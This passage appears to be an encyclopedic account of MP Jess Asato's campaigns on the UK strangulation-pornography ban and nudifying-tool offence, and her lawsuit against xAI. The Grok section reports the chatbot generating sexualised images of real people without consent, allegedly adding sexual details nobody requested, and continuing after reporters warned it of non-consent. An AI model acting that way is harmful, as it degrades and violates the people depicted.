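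There are better arguments for the ban than these numbers. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who campaigned for it, argues that there is no safe way to strangle someone and that the risks include brain damage (McGlynn (2025), in *Strangulation in Porn to be Illegal*). Asato's former employer SafeLives points out that victims whose partners have strangled them are at far higher risk of being killed. Its *Statement on new laws targeting online abuse and pornography* also cites reports in Bertin's review of boys as young as ten asking teachers how to choke girls during sex. The homicide finding comes from abusive relationships, so it doesn't apply directly to couples who choose the practice. The reports about children are relevant to pornography, and even the critical article in Dazed accepts that online pornography helped to make choking normal.

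### The dispute of November 2026

Most of the public argument came in the weeks around the start date. Grierson (2026), in *Pornography showing strangulation and incest to be banned in UK*, reported that campaigners welcomed the legislation in mid-October. Over the weekend before the offences took effect, Asato replied on X to people who were worried about them, including sex workers.

One sex worker said the law was so vague that it was punitive, and Asato replied that "face-sitting without obstructing breathing is unlikely to be prohibited". Asato also posted a list of content that she said the British Board of Film Classification refused to pass even in the R18 category, including choking or gagging during oral sex. Jessica Starling objected that this described the way many people have oral sex, and that British performers might now own hundreds of gigabytes of illegal video. Asato responded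 with a link to an article about oral sex and throat cancer.

She had deleted the posts by 3 November, but the Dutch blog GeenStijl kept a record of them in *Ondertussen in het Britse Parlement*. The political website Guido Fawkes accused her of factual errors in *Labour MP Leading Campaign Against Blowjobs Gets Her Facts Wrong* (2026).

Her critics had good reason to complain about those replies. The classifiers' list governs what a shop may sell on disc, while the new offence covers strangulation and suffocation. Asato cited the list when asked about the offence, which made the Act sound broader than it is. The cancer article was about a virus that people can catch through oral sex, and had nothing to do with pornography or breathing. Guido Fawkes also reported that she calls herself the author of the ban. She was one of its main advocates in the Commons, but Bertin had recommended it and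 the government wrote the text.

The complaint about vagueness has some basis. Parliament did not define "strangulation" or "suffocation". The Ministry of Justice says that strangulation generally means applying pressure to another person's neck, and suffocation generally means depriving someone of air in a way that affects their breathing, but a court will decide in each case. Ronson had described in the *Law Gazette* a government proposal with a tighter test, which required the act to affect a person's ability to breathe and also amount to battery.

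People need to know in advance whether a file on their computer could send them to prison, even though English criminal law often leaves courts to interpret ordinary words and a list of banned acts would have gaps. One of the ban's leading supporters could say only that something was "unlikely" to be covered. Companies have an obvious reason to be cautious, and the platform iWantClips published a list of categories it would suppress for British users. Elizabeth Nolan Brown explained in Reason that people online then mistook this list for the law.

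The ministry's guidance does not support Brown's further claim that the Act applies retroactively and that anyone who had ever published such an image was now liable. Under the guidance, publication can continue for as long as an image stays available, and people should take the material down before 6 November. Someone who did so in time would not commit the new offence. Brown's concern that police could investigate couples over private recordings is better founded, because a defence helps only once someone has come under suspicion.

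Her main objection was that nobody suffers harm when two adults agree to gentle choking or pretend to be brother and sister. McGlynn would dispute the first example on medical grounds. Under the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, strangling someone is a specific crime, but consent is generally a defence unless it causes serious harm. Oddly, two adults can therefore lawfully do something that a third person can go to prison for watching on a saved video. Jones had limited the step-incest offence to acts that would be illegal in real life, but the strangulation pornography offence does not follow that principle. It has to be justified by the material's effect on viewers, especially young ones, and Asato's evidence was thinnest on that point.

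Charlie Davies made the free-speech argument more bluntly in UnHerd. *Labour's 'extreme' porn ban is a threat to free speech* (Davies, 2026) summed up the party's reasoning as "we know it's disgusting, so we're banning it". That is unfair to Asato, who based her case on harm throughout, though she made the charge easier to bring by using words such as "abhorrent", as she did about step-incest films in the December petition.

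Opinion cut across party lines. In the June 2025 debate, the Conservative Caroline Dinenage had argued against strangulation pornography before Asato spoke, and the Liberal Democrat Liz Jarvis had backed new clause 102. Some criticism came from Asato's own side of politics. *Labour must not be the Mary Whitehouse party* (Soft Power, 2026) compared the government to the campaigner who led the moral crusade against the permissive society in the 1960s and 1970s. It argued that Labour, which had decriminalised homosexuality and ended theatre censorship, was now using prohibition as a distraction from paying for real justice.

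Alongside the offences, the government's *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography* (2026) listed more than £1 billion for work on violence against women and girls, including £550 million for victims' services. It is fair to ask whether that is enough, and Asato had pressed an earlier government on the same question when she worked for SafeLives.

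## AI-made sexual images and the claim against xAI, 2024 to 2026

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI. A nudifying tool can make one from a single ordinary photograph. It keeps the person's real face and replaces their clothes with an invented naked body that suits their pose and skin tone, using patterns it learned from large numbers of other images. Many of these tools don't work on pictures of men or boys.

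### The call for a ban

Asato called for a ban on nudifying tools in November 2024, four months after she entered Parliament. She set out her case in Progressive Britain's *To Deliver on Targets of Halving VAWG in a Decade*. It was already a crime to make, share or possess a sexual deepfake of a child, and earlier that year it had become a crime to share one of an adult without consent, but the software that produced them was legal, cheap and easy to use. She compared this to banning the possession of zombie knives (large blades designed to look menacing) while allowing their sale.

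She repeated the comparison on 26 November in a debate on children's safety online, which Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety* records. She also told MPs that creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent was illegal, but it wasn't yet, and she had been more careful in her article. Parliament made it a crime in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the offence took effect in February 2026. The mistake weakened her case, because in 2024 a man could still lawfully make a fake nude of a colleague if he didn't share it.

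The knife comparison suits an app that only undresses people in photos, but it is less useful for general image generators. These can produce the same pictures but also have many harmless uses, so few people would want to ban their sale.

Asato relied on two figures. The first, that more than half a million children had some experience of sexual deepfakes, came from the online safety charity Internet Matters. The charity surveyed children in 2024, found that 13% of teenagers had such experience, and applied that share to the number of teenagers in the UK. It counted victims, but also teenagers who had come across a fake online or knew someone who had used a nudifying tool. The figure therefore measures how widely teenagers had encountered the problem, but an MP who heard only that half a million children "already have experience of them" could easily have taken it for a number of victims.

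The second figure, that 99% of sexual deepfakes show women and girls, came from Security Hero, a company that reviews identity-protection services. In 2023 it analysed 95,820 deepfake videos from video platforms and pornography sites, and found that 99% of the pornographic ones targeted women. Almost all of these women worked in entertainment, many as singers and actresses in South Korea. The study is good evidence about celebrities, but Asato was talking about schools, where pupils make still pictures of classmates and rarely post them on a public site.

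Better evidence about children shows the same pattern. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse images and has them removed, found girls in 98% of the AI-made abuse material it confirmed in 2024 (*AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed*, 2025).

### From the promise to the offence

In April 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, published research on nudifying tools and called for a ban. Some girls had told her they would rather stay off the internet entirely than risk someone faking a nude picture of them. The tools had thus changed the behaviour of girls whom nobody had targeted, an effect that a count of victims would miss. In a later appeal to peers, she said there was "no good reason" for the tools to exist.

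The Internet Watch Foundation had also campaigned for months. With the helpline Childline, it runs Report Remove, a service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken offline. Between January and September 2025 it confirmed 846 reports, and in 161 of them (19%) the young person said that someone had manipulated at least some of the imagery. Those 161 include cases of ordinary photo editing, so nudifying tools account for fewer. Still, the reports are firmer evidence of harm than the half-million estimate, because each came from a young person asking for help.

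On 18 December 2025 the government promised a ban. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said a new offence would apply to people who profited from the tools or enabled their use. The Internet Watch Foundation credited the decision to its own campaign and those of others. Asato had asked for a ban before the Commissioner's report, but she wasn't the first to raise the idea. Her article quoted earlier polling in which 84% of teenagers and 80% of parents supported one.

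Ministers added the offence to the Crime and Policing Bill, which Asato was also using for her pornography clauses. In a statement of 12 March, the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), an alliance of women's organisations, called the draft offence "extremely limited and essentially unworkable" but gave no reasons. Baroness Bertin, who had led the pornography review, then won a vote in the Lords for an additional offence of possessing software that can produce nude images of another person.

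On 14 April, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, asked MPs to reject the possession offence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she argued that many people use nudifying tools on websites without ever possessing them, and that the government's other measures would already deliver "an effective ban". Those measures included the offence of supplying a tool and a power to bring chatbots such as Grok under the Online Safety Act. Their owners would then have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom.

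Her first reason is true, but another section of the same Act, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime to possess software for making abuse images of children, even though people can also use that software online. Ministers could defend the difference by pointing to the gravity of child abuse, but that defence doesn't depend on where the software is. Some nudifying programs also run on a home computer. Someone who downloaded one before the ban can lawfully keep it, and the police have to wait until he uses it on a woman without her consent.

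The final wording, in section 99 of the Act, bans people from creating, modifying, providing or offering a tool meant for generating fake intimate images. The tool can be a program or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was doing this, so an owner can't avoid liability by adding a disclaimer to a site that plainly sells fake nudes. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Directors and managers who agreed to or connived at the offence are liable as well as the company.

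Defendants have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Internet providers are exempt if they only carry the material, or if they host it unknowingly and remove it promptly once they find out.

The offence came into force on 29 June 2026. Police guidance followed only on 15 October, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The law now treats adults and children differently:

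| Conduct | Fake images of adults, without consent | Fake images of children |
|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Crime since February 2026 | Already a crime in 2024 |
| Sharing an image | Crime since early 2024 | Already a crime in 2024 |
| Making or supplying a tool | Crime since 29 June 2026, up to three years | Crime under the 2026 Act, up to five years; not yet in force in July 2026 |
| Possessing a tool | Not a crime | Same offence and maximum as supplying one |

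In 2024 Asato objected to a law that banned possessing the knife but not selling it. Parliament has now banned selling tools that target adults, but not possessing them.

The offence's provision on conduct abroad applies to UK nationals and British organisations, so a foreign company may also be hard to prosecute unless a court decides that it supplied the tool in Britain. The "reasonable person" test is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because most people would say that a company supplies one for answering questions and making ordinary pictures, even if many users use it to undress women in images.

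For chatbots, much depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write. Jones promised MPs a progress report by the end of 2026. The Conservative Caroline Dinenage thought the approach too narrow because it dealt with illegal content after the event. She said that nobody designs aircraft by waiting for a crash. Asato had also called for chatbots to come under the Online Safety Act, and users of one had already targeted her by the time MPs debated the power.

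### Grok, January 2026

In December 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on Musk's social network X, gained a feature that let users alter a photograph by replying to it with a short request, such as "hey @grok put her in a bikini". The altered image appeared publicly. Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children.

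The group extrapolated from a sample and did not examine the requests behind the images, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented people. In a joint statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes*, more than 100 campaigners and organisations later backed Asato and described all three million images as "non-consensual". The estimate does not support that description, though even a small fraction of three million would be a very large number of victims.

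On 6 January 2026, Asato posted that using AI to strip women without consent was a form of sexual assault. From about 11 January, users used Grok to make sexualised images of her, including a video depicting preparations for an assault. The next day she wrote that she had not consented and called it "digital sexual abuse", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

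Asato told WIRED that she and others reported the posts to X, which repeatedly rejected their complaints and removed the material only after a lawyer wrote to the company, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act has since given platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a report, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

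That rule might not have helped her much. She told WIRED that "much of my content wasn't" nudified and that the problem was the lack of consent. The new criminal offences and takedown duties concern intimate images, and it is uncertain how many of the pictures of her would count. The civil law she has relied on does not require the images to be intimate.

In mid-January xAI restricted image editing and said it would block images of people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when its reporters warned it that the people shown had not agreed.

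### The claim

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened another. Either could lead to a fine, but the Online Safety Act gives victims no right to sue. Asato filed her own claim against xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June. She wanted damages, a formal declaration that the company had acted unlawfully, and an order to stop it from doing so again (James, 2026, *British Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Sexualized Grok Images*). Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told MPs he was "100% behind" her.

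The first ground is misuse of private information. A claimant must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and the court then weighs her privacy against other people's freedom of expression. Asato's solicitor, Lucie Audibert of the law firm AWO, expects the argument to centre on whether a deepfake counts as an image of the victim. Asato's side says it does if someone made it to look exactly like her and to degrade her.

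The second ground is data protection. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and UK law puts duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how the data is used. A controller needs a lawful basis to use the data, must treat people fairly, and must take extra care with data about their sex lives. Asato also relies on Article 25 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, which requires controllers to build protection into a system from the start. She says xAI was the controller both for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images Grok published.

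Asato's claim under Article 25 draws on her wider argument that the images resulted from choices xAI made. Her main evidence is Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions xAI gives the chatbot. Her lawyers say the prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and placed no limits on offensive material or on sexual material involving adults. They also say that xAI weakened earlier filters and that Grok added sexual details no user had asked for. The prompt also required Grok to refuse help with crime, according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

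*A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) framed the case as a test of whether a developer is liable for images "its users generate". Asato would dispute that wording. If Grok added something to a picture that the user had not requested, it is hard to call the user the picture's only author. This is the strongest factual part of her case, provided xAI's records confirm it. AWO says it knows very little about how Grok works, so it will probably need xAI to disclose documents.

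Asato has also compared xAI to the maker of a faulty car. She said in 560 The Answer's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* that recalling the cars doesn't help someone the fault has already injured. The comparison is a sound answer to the January restrictions, since later safeguards don't undo earlier harm, but it is less helpful as a guide to liability. Nobody intends the harm from a brake failure, whereas users asked for these images, and British product safety law was not written to address humiliation. That is partly why her lawyers have had to use privacy and data law instead.

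Before the details of the claim were public, the law firm Slaughter and May noted that English courts had not yet applied either ground to the output of generative AI. It thought a win for Asato could push developers to add safeguards before release, and could encourage claims over other wrongs, such as defamation.

### The July request and xAI's defence

On 28 July Asato asked for a compliance order under the Data Protection Act 2018. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok could not generate images of her or train on her data. The company had not filed a defence by then, and the court had not set a hearing date.

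The order would be hard to design. A filter on her name wouldn't catch a user who uploads her photograph without naming her. To catch that, Grok would have to recognise her face, so the company would need to keep and process more of her data. A rule against sexualising any real person's photograph would avoid this problem and protect other women too, but it is narrower than what she has asked for. Her wording covers all manipulated images, including those that mock her, and people are entitled to mock an MP. A judge who accepts the rest of her case might still limit the order to sexual or abusive images.

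The company's defence is dated 29 October. By then it had renamed itself SpaceXSI, after Musk's businesses merged under his rocket company, SpaceX. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company denies all liability and says Asato is not entitled to the order. The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that she could not expect privacy in the remaining ones because reasonable viewers would see that they were "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". On data protection, it says that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

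The privacy argument is serious. English law gives people no general right to control pictures of themselves, and an obvious fake reveals nothing true about the person's body or life. But judges have accepted since *McKennitt v Ash*, a 2006 case about a memoir, that information can be private even if it is false. The court will have to decide whether that principle extends to a falsehood nobody believes. Asato's best answer is that the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone believing the fake is real. The defence is also weaker on the material the company took down, because removing a video after a complaint doesn't settle whether making it was lawful.

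Its data protection argument looks weaker. A controller is whoever decides the purposes and means of using the data, and a company can do that without choosing the words of each request. More than one party can be a controller at once. Asato replied on 19 November that the company "wants to have it both ways". She reads the defence as an admission that the company built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, and published the results from an account it controls. If the court agrees with that reading, the company will find it hard to present itself as a bystander.

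SpaceXSI described its position more fully after the US states of Oregon and Virginia sued it on 23 November over sexualised images, including images of children. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the company called such material "abhorrent" and blamed people who broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Asato claims that there were few safeguards to circumvent in January. The High Court has not ruled on either account, and reports of the defence in late November gave no hearing date.
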